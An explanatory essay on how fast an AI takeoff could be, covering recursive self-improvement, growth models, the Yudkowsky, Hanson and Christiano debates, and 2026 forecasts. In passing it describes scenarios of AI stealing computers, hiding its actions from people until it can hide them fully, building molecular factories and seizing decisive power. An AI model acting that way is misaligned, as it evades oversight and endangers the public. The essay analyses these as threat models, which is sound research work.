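# Arguments against a scale-free fast takeoff of AI: physical bottlenecks, capability leakage and the human-AI centaur period

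## What a fast takeoff is, and what makes it scale-free

Takeoff is the transition from AI about as capable as people to AI far more capable than them, together with the changes in the world that follow. Forecasters disagree about how long it would last, from days to decades, and about whether one company or country could come out of it ahead of everyone else. Much of the disagreement stems from recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does that research better. If this mechanism is strong enough, it leads to an intelligence explosion, a period of rapidly accelerating growth in AI capability.

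The statistician I. J. Good gave the argument its classic form in 1965. He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far outdoes even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and Good concluded that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) points out that Good left a step implicit. The process repeats, with the second machine designing a third, the third a fourth, and so on. Even with that step, the argument establishes only that a loop exists, not how much each machine improves on the last or how long each round takes. Most disputes about takeoff speed are about those two quantities.

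A loop of this kind can be very weak. *Superintelligence 6*, part of Katja Grace's reading guide to Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, uses Google as an example. Suppose its staff spend about 0.5% of their working hours on web searches, and the company makes searching 10% faster. The staff save 0.05% of their time, so the next improvement arrives about 1.0005 times as fast, a difference nobody would notice. Bostrom calls the point where the loop begins to matter "crossover". Beyond it, the system's own work contributes more to its further improvement than outsiders' work does.

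### Loops in software and loops in hardware

AI can speed up its own development in several ways, which differ greatly in what they require. An AI system can improve the training process so that the next model arrives sooner or is more capable. It can also adjust its own trained parameters or rewrite its harness, the surrounding program through which a model uses tools and carries out tasks. All of this is software work on existing machines. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* describes such a loop, in which better algorithms would let the population of digital researchers double, the larger population would find further improvements, and the population would double again, until the process approached some other limit.

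AI could also design better chips for existing factories, or find better ways to make chips. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* treats this as a separate path to an explosion. Even if no single system became any cleverer, more hardware would run more AI researchers, who would produce still more hardware, as long as hardware improvements did not become much harder to find. But new chips have to be made in a fabrication plant, a new manufacturing process may need a new plant, and enough new plants and data centres will need new power stations. Each round of improvement therefore includes time for manufacturing and construction.

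### The growth formula

Economists usually model these loops with a differential equation. If A is AI capability, t is time and k is a constant, then

dA/dt = k × A^p

The exponent p measures how strongly present capability feeds into further growth. At p = 1, growth is exponential and every doubling takes the same time. Below 1, each doubling takes longer than the one before. Above 1, each doubling takes less time, and the formula gives an infinite A at a finite date.

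The time to double from level A is proportional to A^(1−p), so each doubling takes 2^(1−p) times as long as the one before. For p = 2 that factor is one half. For p = 1.1 it is about 0.93, and the infinite series of doublings takes about fifteen times as long as the first one. If the first takes a year, the asymptote is about fifteen years away. An exponent above 1 therefore guarantees that growth accelerates, but the takeoff can still take many years.

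The factor 2^(1−p) does not contain A, so a system's next doubling shortens in the same proportion whether the system is just starting out or is already a million times more capable. A takeoff can be called scale-free if each round of improvement shortens the next in this way at every level, from one program to the world economy, so that no fixed delay sets the pace. The phrase is a description, not the name of an existing theory. A single fixed delay breaks the pattern. If a necessary step takes two years, it hardly matters while doublings take ten years, but it sets the pace once they would otherwise take a month.

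Whether p exceeds 1 is an empirical question. Forethought derives the exponent for a case in which AI already does research as well as a person, and A is the efficiency with which it uses compute, the computing power that trains and runs AI systems. Efficiency then counts twice, because it is what the researchers are improving and it also determines how many AI researchers a fixed stock of chips can run. Two effects lower p. Researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work, and good ideas become harder to find. Let λ be the share of a proportional increase in researchers that survives duplication (1 if none is lost), and β the rate at which ideas get harder to find. Then p = 1 + λ − β, so p exceeds 1 and growth heads for an asymptote when λ is larger than β.

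Forecasters often express the same threshold in terms of r, the returns to research effort, which is the number of times AI efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. The loop accelerates if r is above 1 and fades if it is below 1. Based on past algorithmic research, 80,000 Hours says there is a good chance that r is above 1, but that it could be below.

The AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff gave an early example of the accelerating case in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985). In Forethought's simplified version, computer speeds double in two years, and AI researchers then do the work of improving them further. These researchers run on the computers they improve, so each doubling of computer speed doubles their own speed and halves the time to the next doubling. The series of doubling times, in years, is 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, which sums to 4, so infinitely many doublings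 fit within four years. This is the formula with p = 2.

Solomonoff assumed that the cost of computing halved every four years, and estimated that the halving time would fall to two years once artificial computer scientists were as numerous as human ones. His equations reach infinity after 4.62, 11.11 or 21.51 years, depending on how much people spend on the machines. The middle figure is for yearly spending of one tenth of what it would cost, at starting prices, to match the whole human computer science community. He wrote that such results usually "indicate a breakdown of the validity of the equations", and concluded from the 11-year case only that growth by a factor of at least 100 seemed very likely.

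Forethought doubts that anyone in the field expects capability to become infinite, and notes that a true asymptote would require the generation time, the time needed to go once around the loop, to shrink towards zero. A curve that eventually levels off can still follow the formula closely for a while, and if its limit is high enough, it can rise by many orders of magnitude in that time. The open question is how far the acceleration continues before slower growth takes over.

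### Speed of what, and for whom

The word "takeoff" covers three separate questions: how fast AI capability grows, how fast the world changes as a result, and how concentrated the gains are. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Tom Davidson of Forethought separates capability from its effects. He measures how fast capability grows by the time from AI that could readily automate 20% of economic tasks to AI that could automate all of them. Whether firms do automate those tasks depends on deployment decisions and bottlenecks.

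Expert surveys suggest how wide the gap between AI's capabilities and their use in the economy might be. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, cite a survey in which the median date for machines outperforming humans at every task was 2047, while the median for full automation of labour was 2116. The answers date from 2023 and are out of date as forecasts. Sarma and colleagues also warn that how a question is framed can move answers by ten to fifteen years, though a shift of that size would still leave most of the 69-year difference between the two medians.

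Concentration is also a separate question, since an intelligence explosion could in principle advance all the leading projects at the same rate, with none pulling ahead. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* gives an interpretation of the positions of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and persistent advocate of fast takeoff; Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher; the economist Robin Hanson; and a generic sceptic.

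| | Intelligence explosion? | Growth of the economy afterwards | Advanced AI spread among many systems? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | Yes | Ever faster, with no significant doublings on the way | No |
| Christiano | Yes | Ever faster, with complete doublings of about a year on the way | Yes |
| Hanson | No | Doubles every few weeks or months | Yes |
| Sceptic | No | Doubles over years or longer | Yes |

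Yudkowsky and Christiano both expect an explosion but disagree about who will control the result. Hanson doesn't expect one, yet he foresees an economy that doubles within months, which is an upheaval by any ordinary standard. Classifying these views only as "fast" or "slow" misrepresents at least one of them.

Speed also differs from smoothness. *Continuity Assumptions* distinguishes a sudden jump in ability from a very steep slope. On a slope, systems of intermediate ability exist, and developers can in principle study them and slow down. Davidson assumed no jump but still gave a takeoff of less than a year a probability of about 15%, so developers might not have long to study the intermediate systems.

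### Three yardsticks

Bostrom classifies takeoffs by how long AI takes to go from human level to superintelligence, meaning AI radically beyond human ability. A fast takeoff lasts minutes to days, a moderate one months to years, and a slow one decades or centuries. The endpoints are vague, and many people now use "fast takeoff" to mean one that lasts months, which Bostrom would call moderate.

Christiano defines takeoff speed by economic growth instead. According to the research group AI Impacts, he calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, far above anything on record for the world as a whole. Even a slow takeoff would therefore involve extraordinary growth, but that growth would give warning before the one-year doubling. AI Impacts looked for past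 cases in which output doubled in some number of years without having earlier doubled in four times that number. It found only two, one between 4,000 and 3,000 BC and another, most likely, between 10,000 and 4,000 BC. By this measure, history favours a gradual takeoff, though estimates of prehistoric world output are limited evidence.

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, offers a third measure in Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal*. She supposes that in 2028 AI can do all the intellectual work of scientists in fields such as batteries, materials, industrial chemistry, robotics and spacecraft. Her measure is how much progress each calendar year would then bring, counted in years of human progress at those fields' average pace over the last twenty years or so.

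In Cotra's fast picture, AI that fully automates AI research starts a software feedback loop and becomes unfathomably superhuman within months. Physical technology barely changes during that time, but the AI then takes only months, weeks or days to create things that would have taken people centuries, such as molecular nanotechnology or spacecraft that approach the speed of light. In the slow picture, a self-accelerating loop starts only once machines have also taken over the physical side of making AI. Progress is more gradual, and signs of it appear in the physical world before AI can fully replace scientists, but the world still becomes unrecognisable within years. Cotra suspects that most sceptics about AI risk hold neither view, and expect research to go modestly faster or merely to avoid stagnation.

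Historical examples make old-pace years easier to grasp. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists developments from 1925 to 2025, including the discovery of DNA's structure, computer science, penicillin, jet aircraft and the atomic bomb, and presents a thought experiment in which a century like that happens in a decade. In Cotra's fast picture, several such centuries happen in less than a year.

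### Winners, teams and three objections

Cotra's measure also shows why takeoff speed matters for power. If a six-month lead in AI turns into a lead of centuries in weapons, the leader probably gains a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead in technology and other resources large enough to dominate the world. The leader might then establish a singleton, which *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent threats to its own supremacy and to control the major features of its domain. Bostrom's examples include a democratic world republic, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine and a moral code that everyone has reason to enforce. States could also create a singleton by agreement, without any of them having a decisive strategic advantage.

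The term "centaur" comes from chess, where it means a human and a computer playing as a team. The centaur period in a given field is the time during which human-AI teams do better than either humans or AI alone. It can end in one field long before it ends in another. The far extreme is what Cotra, in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, calls self-sufficient AI, meaning systems joined to factories, mines, chip plants and robots so that they need neither thought nor labour from people. Cotra thinks this is nearly imminent, while the journalist Timothy B. Lee, in the same interview, thinks it may never happen.

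Three arguments against a scale-free fast takeoff follow from these distinctions. The physical bottlenecks argument is that AI can improve its software quickly, but chips, factories, power supplies and experiments take time that greater intelligence cannot eliminate. The capability leakage argument is that a leader's advances reach its rivals through publication, staff moves, copying, theft or independent rediscovery before the leader can use them to become dominant. The centaur argument is that people working with AI will outperform AI working alone for some time, so an AI acting without human help would face stronger opponents than unaided humans.

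## The case for a fast takeoff led by one project

The full case that one project could outgrow the rest of the world has four premises. First, each round of AI improving AI takes less time than the last, and this continues well after AI passes human ability. Second, the gains stay with the project that makes them. Third, humans soon stop contributing anything, so progress no longer has to wait for them. Fourth, superior intelligence quickly turns into physical power.

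A takeoff will be fast if AI can improve itself without people and each cycle of improvement is shorter than the last. For one project to dominate, it must also keep its gains and turn them into power before anyone else catches up. Many people who now forecast a takeoff within a few years argue only that it will be fast.

### Yudkowsky on the returns to thinking

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) asks how much more thinking ability a mind gains by spending its thinking on improving itself. To show why the answer matters, he describes the nuclear pile that Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that can split other atoms. The reaction grows if each neutron leads, on average, to more than one new neutron. In Fermi's pile this average, called k, was 1.0006, and the pile's output doubled every two minutes.

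Growth was that slow only because about 0.6% of the neutrons emerged late, from the breakdown of fission products. k was 0.9946 for the prompt neutrons alone, too low to sustain a reaction. If the prompt neutrons alone had reached 1.0006, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second. The gain per round is the same in both cases, but shorter rounds make the growth 1,200 times as fast. In Yudkowsky's "hard takeoff", each round of self-improvement brings a large gain and takes little time, as in a pile whose prompt k is far above 1.

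He contrasts this with two milder outcomes. If k is below 1, each further gain in ability takes exponentially more effort and AI progress fizzles out. If k is barely above 1, AI speeds up the world economy, but no single system contributes more than a tiny part of the progress. He attributes roughly this second view to Hanson.

For a hard takeoff to happen, an AI must avoid waiting for new chip factories. Yudkowsky argues that an AI, like any investor, would put its effort where returns come fastest. A return of 0.1% an hour compounds to about 6,300-fold in a year, far more than an investment that returns 100-fold after a year. He therefore expects the AI to start by rewriting its code and renting or stealing computers, and to gain enough from this to invent faster ways of making hardware. But the hourly return would have to continue for about 4,600 consecutive hours, or more than six months,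 just to match the 100-fold gain.

Yudkowsky's main evidence for high returns is human evolution. He finds no sign in the fossil record that each improvement in the brains of human ancestors took ten times as long as the one before, even though natural selection works by blind mutation and did not become more effective over time. He then imagines replacing the steady outside pressure of selection with a mind that improves itself, so that the pressure grows with each improvement.

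The growth formula from the previous section shows how much this step can deliver. Let P be the total effort spent on improvement so far, and suppose it buys intelligence I = P^a. Once the mind supplies the effort itself, P grows at a rate proportional to I, and it follows that

dI/dt is proportional to I^(2 − 1/a)

The doublings therefore get shorter only if a is above 1. With linear returns (a = 1), growth could still be very fast, but no more than exponential. Yudkowsky reads the evolutionary record as showing linear or moderately superlinear returns, which allows either outcome, and the fossils of one lineage are probably not enough to tell which is right. Returns to mutation and selection may also be a poor guide to returns to computer science.

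Yudkowsky has a separate reason for thinking that humans would soon have little to contribute. Human brains evolved to make bows and arrows and to outwit other humans, and most people can't multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads. He infers that intelligence can go far beyond the human level, and he knows of no reason why progress should become much harder just as AI reaches that level.

He also expects any self-improving system either to stall without outside help or to grow rapidly, with only a narrow range in between. If the range is narrow, the leader crosses it quickly, probably while its rivals are still stalled, which would favor dominance by one project as well as a fast takeoff.

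### Why weaker systems might not matter

Christiano objects that a slightly worse AI will come before any incredibly intelligent one and would already have transformed the world. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a written exchange about Christiano's essay on takeoff speeds, Yudkowsky accepts that the weaker system will come first but denies that its effects must be almost as large.

Most of Yudkowsky's examples are of technologies that achieved very little when they were nearly complete. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, contained only a little new technology, yet it broke the trend in Go performance. He knows of no earlier company that had 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and 10% of Amazon's value. He estimates that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the human brain's machinery but far less than 10% of humanity's impact.

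Other examples concern thresholds in the surrounding world. An AI that can hide only 95% of what it is doing has a reason to wait until it is sure it can hide everything. Designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day achieves little if regulators take up most of the time before anyone can use it. Weak AI could therefore change the economy little until a system arrives that can get around such obstacles. In 2021, Yudkowsky expected world output to keep growing at about 5% a year until everyone suddenly died.

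These examples show that Christiano's inference can fail, but not that it will fail for AI. Yudkowsky offers them as possibilities that nobody has ruled out. The comparison with chimpanzees is especially open to dispute. Christiano notes that evolution did not select chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas AI developers try to make every model useful, so usefulness should rise more smoothly. Yudkowsky replies that evolution still added many abilities at once through a small change in design, so designs of that kind exist for AI developers to find. That is a fair point about what is possible, but it doesn't show how likely developers are to find such a design before their weaker systems have spread widely.

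### From a fast takeoff to a single leader

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* argues that a faster takeoff makes it more likely that one project will dominate. Rival projects are rarely equally advanced. If the leader is some months ahead and the takeoff lasts days, the leader will finish before anyone else begins. If the takeoff lasts decades, several projects will probably go through it at the same time, and the leader will find it hard to stay ahead. A takeoff of months or a few years could produce either outcome.

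Acceleration strengthens Bostrom's argument, because a fixed lead in time becomes a growing lead in capability. Suppose two projects follow the same curve, one of them six months behind. If growth is exponential, the ratio of their capabilities stays constant. If the curve is instead the simplified version of Solomonoff's, with its asymptote after four years, the leader begins only 12.5% ahead. Six months before it reaches the asymptote, it is twice as capable as the follower. One month before, it is seven times as capable, and one day before, more than 180 times.

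This calculation assumes that the follower learns nothing from the leader. Copying reduces the follower's delay, and if copying were instant, there would be no gap to widen. The calculation also assumes that the leader can use its advantage in time. In Yudkowsky's 2013 sketch, an AI orders custom proteins from commercial laboratories and uses them to build molecular factories, without needing an industrial base of its own.

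### Byrnes and a new kind of AI

In 2025 the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes gave an argument for a sudden, local takeoff that does not depend on AI improving AI. He believes that large language models, the technology behind current chatbots, will never become superintelligent, but that a different kind of learning algorithm will. He cites the human brain as evidence that such an algorithm exists and is fairly simple. The brain's design has to fit into a genome of about 25,000 genes, which also specify the rest of the body. People have invented farming, science and rockets with that one design.

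Byrnes guesses that developers could train an AI of this kind on something like a single gaming graphics card, with a thousandth of the compute used to train language models in 2022. He expects superintelligence to take 0 to 30 person-years of research once the new approach does anything impressive that language models cannot do. He thinks the AI would go from "seemingly irrelevant" to superintelligent in at most two years, and might do so in a single training run.

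Byrnes argues that language models became useful early because they imitate human writing. A brain-like AI would lack this head start and would have to work its way up to human understanding, much as AlphaZero learned Go from scratch by playing against itself. By the time it could use language and do valuable intellectual work, its developers would already have solved the hard problems, and running it faster, making more copies and enlarging its networks would take it far past people. He says anyone who expects a slower transition should be able to name an obstacle that would hold the system back for years, but only after it had become impressive.

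Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, named compute efficiency as one. An early version of the new AI might need a thousand times as much compute as a human brain to match top experts, and closing that gap would take time. Meanwhile, developers would run it on large clusters. Greenblatt therefore expects someone to use a much bigger cluster to train a system that automates large parts of AI research, more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card.

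Greenblatt also doubts that a simple core means quick development. He suggests that a 30-page guide could convey the core of modern language models, but they took many years to build. Even in Go, programs took years to pass through the human range. For a program like AlphaZero, he estimates that going from a skilled human's level to a strongly superhuman one takes 30 to 300 times as much compute. He expects developers to add imitation to the new approach, or combine it with language models, because that would give them useful results sooner.

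Byrnes answers that imitation would be a hindrance, because someone who reflexively repeated what others said would learn less than someone who replied "huh?" when confused. He compares language models to the older Go programs and the new approach to AlphaGo. Greenblatt points out that, on this analogy, language models would automate a substantial share of human work before the new approach overtook them, and the new approach would still need vast computing resources. This scenario differs greatly from one in which a small group surprises an unprepared world.

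Byrnes presents his figure of 0 to 30 person-years as a guess, and it depends on his prior belief that language models will stall. If training takes so little compute, it would also be harder for one project to dominate, because tens of thousands of actors could train such a system once they knew the method, as Byrnes himself expects. The first group would lead only if it finished before the method got out. Byrnes thinks it might, because so little work would remain.

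### The forecasts of November 2026

Most current forecasts of a fast takeoff assume that the AI systems developers are already building will take over AI research. In 2024, Situational Awareness' *From AGI to Superintelligence* estimated that automated research could probably compress a decade of algorithmic progress into less than a year. In May 2026, Clark wrote in *Import AI 455* that a model might train its own successor without human help within a year or two, most plausibly starting with a model behind the frontier.

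The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, described this kind of takeoff in *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario published in April 2025. *AI 2027* gave 2027 as the single most likely year for AI with general human-level ability, though the forecasters' median dates were somewhat later. In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported that their forecasts had hardly changed. On 10 November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) moved the forecast dates sharply earlier.

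The main reason was METR's estimate, published five days earlier, that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI. Lifland and colleagues estimated from this that AI alone was speeding up progress 1.7-fold, five months ahead of the 2025 scenario. The chance of so large an effect by November was less than 4% even in the most aggressive version of their August model.

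They forecast two milestones. A "superhuman AI researcher" is an AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. All the authors now think this will probably arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development down. "Top-expert-dominating AI" outperforms the best human experts at virtually every task, and the authors give it a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. They used several methods to date the superhuman researcher:

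| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in models' judgement about which research to pursue | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how far AI has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in how much staff say AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the growth in research speed-up per point on a general capability index | July or December 2027 |
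| Apply a simple model of a software feedback loop by Tom Davidson | Some time in 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of the group's own model that match METR's estimate | February 2027 (median) |

The agreement between the methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because they draw on much of the same recent data, a good deal of it from Anthropic. The earliest date also comes from an odd procedure, in which Lifland and colleagues took a model that had given the observed acceleration a very low probability and kept only the rare runs that reproduced it. Those runs may have the right speed in November 2026 for the wrong reasons, in which case they are a poor guide to 2027. The authors say they have reached no strong conclusion about why the model failed to predict the acceleration.

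In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) makes the more basic objection that METR's measurements of how much AI speeds up AI research have no bearing on the next step, from an AI that excels at AI research to one that excels at everything. Sceptics tend to doubt that step because progress in other fields may depend on data that is slow to collect. If Tadepalli is right, the new evidence supports the 2027 date for a superhuman researcher much better than it supports the 35–65% for expertise in every field.

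Other forecasters agree with the direction of the update but think it is too large. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat below 50%, and would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo puts the chance that an intelligence explosion takes AI past every human expert before 2029 at more than 50%, while the researcher Ege Erdil puts it at about 20%.

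By METR's estimate, AI systems have already had a large effect, at least in AI research. Byrnes had expected language models to remain research aids, in the same category as code editors, and Yudkowsky had thought that the systems before the decisive one might have little effect. A later system could still cross a threshold that changes everything, but it would do so in a field that AI had already sped up.

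### Patel's change of mind

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had been sceptical of short timelines because he thought models could not learn on the job. Earlier in 2026 he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

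Part of his evidence comes from inside the companies. Anthropic reported that its model Claude "led" more than 26% of its AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. At OpenAI, the tenth of researchers who used internal coding agents most went from about $1,000 of use a day at the start of the summer to over $7,000 by the end of August. These figures show how much the companies rely on AI, but spending on agents measures input and may not rise with discoveries.

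Patel's main argument is an analogy with mathematics. In 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2025 they won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in 2026 one solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. The philosopher Toby Ord objects that AI has automated proof but has shown very little ability to ask powerful questions or open up new fields. Patel grants this but argues that it matters less in AI research. Mathematicians often value a solved conjecture only as a means to understanding, while AI companies want whatever makes training cheaper or models more capable, whether or not anyone understands why it works.

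He gives the example of the transformer, the network design behind modern language models, published in 2017. By then many researchers had already identified attention, one of its central ideas. Patel reports that the AI researcher Sholto Douglas thinks someone could have invented the transformer two years earlier. If many advances are combinations of known ideas that no one has tried yet, persistent systems with wide knowledge should find them quickly.

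Patel answered his critics eleven days later in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026). One reader, who used AI at work every day, saw nothing like the progress he described. Patel agreed that current models are worse than humans at almost everything, but said his argument does not depend on their being broadly competent. GPT-6 still can't replace his video editor, but it is far better than GPT-3 at nearly every task. If AI that is good only at machine-learning research can make that much progress in one year, broad competence could follow soon afterwards.

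Cindy Wu's harder objection was that someone must define a measure before improving it, and that most of the work is turning a vague goal such as general intelligence into a measure that a model can't game. Patel replied that good measures already exist, such as how well a model predicts text it has not seen, how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game, and whether a model trained only on material from before 1700 could work out general relativity. He added that improvements in learning methods tend to carry over from one field to another. Researchers designed the transformer for translation, but it also works for images.

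Wu had also accused Patel of assuming that AI would simply automate the production of data. Patel and his collaborators compared datasets and network designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that better data explained more of the progress in pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from a large body of text, than better network designs did. The data improved mainly through better filtering and better synthetic data. Machine-learning researchers do that work without expertise in other fields, so Patel expects AI systems doing research to be able to do it too.

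This is a good answer for pre-training, but it doesn't address all of Wu's objection. The comparison used public datasets, and companies may get more of their progress from private data. Better prediction of text also doesn't guarantee competence in work whose results nobody can reliably score, such as running an organisation. Patel's case is stronger for fast progress in AI research than for the spread of that progress to every other field by 2030.

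### Who assumes a dominant project

Yudkowsky describes a scenario in which a single AI pulls away from the world economy, and Byrnes expects that some AI will almost unavoidably gain a decisive strategic advantage. He thinks gradually deploying weaker systems would not prevent this, because each large step up in intelligence opens opportunities that earlier systems could not use. The first AI to reach such a step could then outbid or crush the rest. Bostrom argues that whether the leader becomes dominant depends on how long the takeoff lasts compared with the leader's head start.

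The forecasts from 2026 are mainly about speed. Patel's and Clark's arguments would work equally well if five companies automated their research in the same month. Christiano, who has long argued for a gradual takeoff, now sees a one-in-three chance of superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*. His forecast doesn't require a single project to be far ahead either.

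Lifland and colleagues nearly reject the claim that the leading project would keep its gains to itself. If an American company soon trains a superhuman AI researcher, they think theft would probably give China the method behind it, and possibly its trained parameters too.

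## The case for a slower takeoff shared by many

The expectation that a leader's secrets will soon get out long predates the forecasts of 2026. Robin Hanson relied on it in late 2008, when he and Yudkowsky argued on the blog Overcoming Bias about whether a single AI could outgrow the world. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, a guide on the forum LessWrong, records that the two debated again in person in June 2011 and that Hanson returned to the subject in 2014. Other critics of a fast takeoff doubt it for different reasons and disagree with one another about a great deal. Some expect enormous change within a few years, while others think institutions will slow down almost anything that AI companies invent.

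### Hanson on innovation in small pieces

Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed first about what makes a system capable. Yudkowsky thought a few deep insights into the design of minds could be enough. Hanson thought capability comes mostly from a huge stock of particular methods, tools and facts, each of which helps a little with a few tasks. People find these pieces in many different places, and others buy, copy or rediscover them. A team that uses everyone's improvements therefore advances faster than even an unusually clever team that relies on its own.

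On this view, to outgrow the world, a project must produce improvements faster than everyone else combined. If it does 1% of the world's AI research, it must be about a hundred times as productive per unit of effort as its rivals just to match them. Hanson granted that better tools help people make still better tools. But this has been happening across the whole economy for centuries, and no single workshop has grown far ahead of the rest. "Dreams of Autarky", one of his pieces in the collected debate by Hanson, Yudkowsky and colleagues, criticizes futurists for repeatedly imagining things that need nothing from outside, although real economies have grown richer by becoming more interdependent.

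Hanson still expected rapid change. He thought software copies of human brains, which he calls emulations, were a more likely route to human-level machines than AI written by hand. Firms could copy such workers cheaply, so the economy might double within weeks or months, with many firms taking part. Carl Shulman replied in the same debate that emulations could also lead to a hard takeoff.

Events since 2008 have supported parts of both positions. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later attempt to score the two men's predictions, treats their disagreement over Cyc as easy to judge. Hanson had defended Cyc, a project to build an artificial intelligence from a vast database of logically connected facts, and Yudkowsky had been right to think it unpromising. Having a lot of knowledge did turn out to matter, since language models learn from enormous amounts of human writing. But they learn it through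 one general method, which is closer to what Yudkowsky had in mind.

The failure of Cyc doesn't refute Hanson's economic argument, which concerns who finds improvements and who gets to use them. The argument would fail if most progress came from a few large insights that one company could keep secret. It would also fail if one company did most of the world's AI research, which is easier to imagine now than in 2008. Once AI systems do the research, a company's share of it depends heavily on how many chips it owns, and it can increase that share much faster than it could hire half of the world's researchers.

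### Christiano on the slightly worse version

Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, argues for gradual takeoff without relying on a theory of innovation. It is easier to work out how to build a slightly worse version of a system than the system itself, so someone will build the worse version first. That version would already bring nearly as much economic growth and military power as the system that follows it. The first superintelligence would therefore arrive in a world full of AI systems that are nearly as powerful.

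Christiano applies the same reasoning to recursive self-improvement. He argues that before any AI is great at improving itself, developers will already be using AI that is mediocre at it. He also doubts that progress will leap forward when the last human leaves a process, because by then the remaining people will be improving the output only modestly.

Yudkowsky's counterexamples point to one gap in this argument. There is a second gap even if each system is nearly as useful as the one that follows it. The argument shows that a slightly worse system comes first, but not how much earlier it comes. If it comes three years earlier, the world has time to adapt and rivals have time to catch up. Three weeks would be too short for either, so the order would hardly matter even if Christiano is right about it.

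Even Christiano's "slow" takeoff, in which world output doubles in four years, is extremely fast by historical standards. If successive doublings take four years, two years and one year, the economy grows eightfold in seven years. At 3% annual growth, that would take about seventy years. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* also notes that a "slow takeoff" can be fast. If a gradual and a sudden takeoff end on the same date, the gradual one puts more powerful AI into the world earlier, so disruption starts sooner.

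A gradual takeoff gives people the chance to correct mistakes. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* explains that nobody has to get everything right in advance if takeoff is gradual, whereas a sudden takeoff requires a finished theory of how to align AI before anyone can test it. The drawback is that a gradual takeoff would be messy. Competition among companies and states would decide most of the outcome, and only a few actors, such as the American and Chinese governments, would have much control over it.

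Events up to December 2026 partly fit this picture. AI sped up AI research before it could take the research over, as Christiano expected. But *MIRI Conversations Technology Forecasting and Gradualism* summarises the gradualist story as one in which the world "already looks pretty crazy" and output has grown a great deal by the time AI reaches general human ability. World output is growing far more slowly than the 19% a year needed to double in four years. If a superhuman AI researcher does arrive in 2027, the economy will probably still look fairly ordinary, which is closer to what Yudkowsky predicted.

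Christiano's forecast has moved a long way in that direction. In Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*, he gives a one-in-three chance of a government-toppling superintelligence in the coming year if nothing slows development. A takeover that soon would leave no time for a four-year doubling first, so it would be hard to call the takeoff slow in his 2018 sense. His argument about weaker versions could still be correct, but the world would have had much less warning than he once hoped.

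### Erdil and Naam on whether the loop is strong enough

In the discussion that Patel published on 27 November 2026, Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, says he disagrees with both Christiano and Daniel Kokotajlo mainly about how far they believe in a "software-only singularity". In this scenario, the stock of chips and the supply of data are fixed, except for data that AI systems generate themselves. Better AI uses these resources more efficiently to improve AI further, and the loop continues through many orders of magnitude before it fades. The result might be ten years of progress in six months.

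Erdil thinks the evidence is too thin for high confidence that AI will bring ten years of progress in six months. He puts the chance of this happening within the next three years at 10–20%, while Kokotajlo puts it at more than 50%. Such progress would be a twentyfold speed-up. In November, the AI Futures Project estimated that AI alone was speeding up progress at Anthropic 1.7-fold. The disagreement is about whether the feedback loop behind that 1.7-fold speed-up will reach twentyfold without more chips and more data from the world.

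Kokotajlo's answer has two steps. He thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI will fully automate AI research in 2027, though it could take until 2028 or 2029. He thinks progress will then probably accelerate a lot, and weaknesses such as current models' need for large amounts of data will "melt away". The second step is the vulnerable one, because if the need for data is among the things holding research back, it may keep progress from accelerating enough to remove that need. Kokotajlo could reply that a modest speed-up might be enough to fix the problem, and that progress would then be much faster. Neither side has the measurements to settle this.

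Erdil still expects AI to become highly capable. He predicts that in 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on Steam, a large online games shop, and robots will be able to do simple jobs such as folding laundry at roughly human speed. His median date for full automation is 2040. He and Kokotajlo agree that the difference between their probabilities is not huge, and that in either case civilisation needs a plan it doesn't have.

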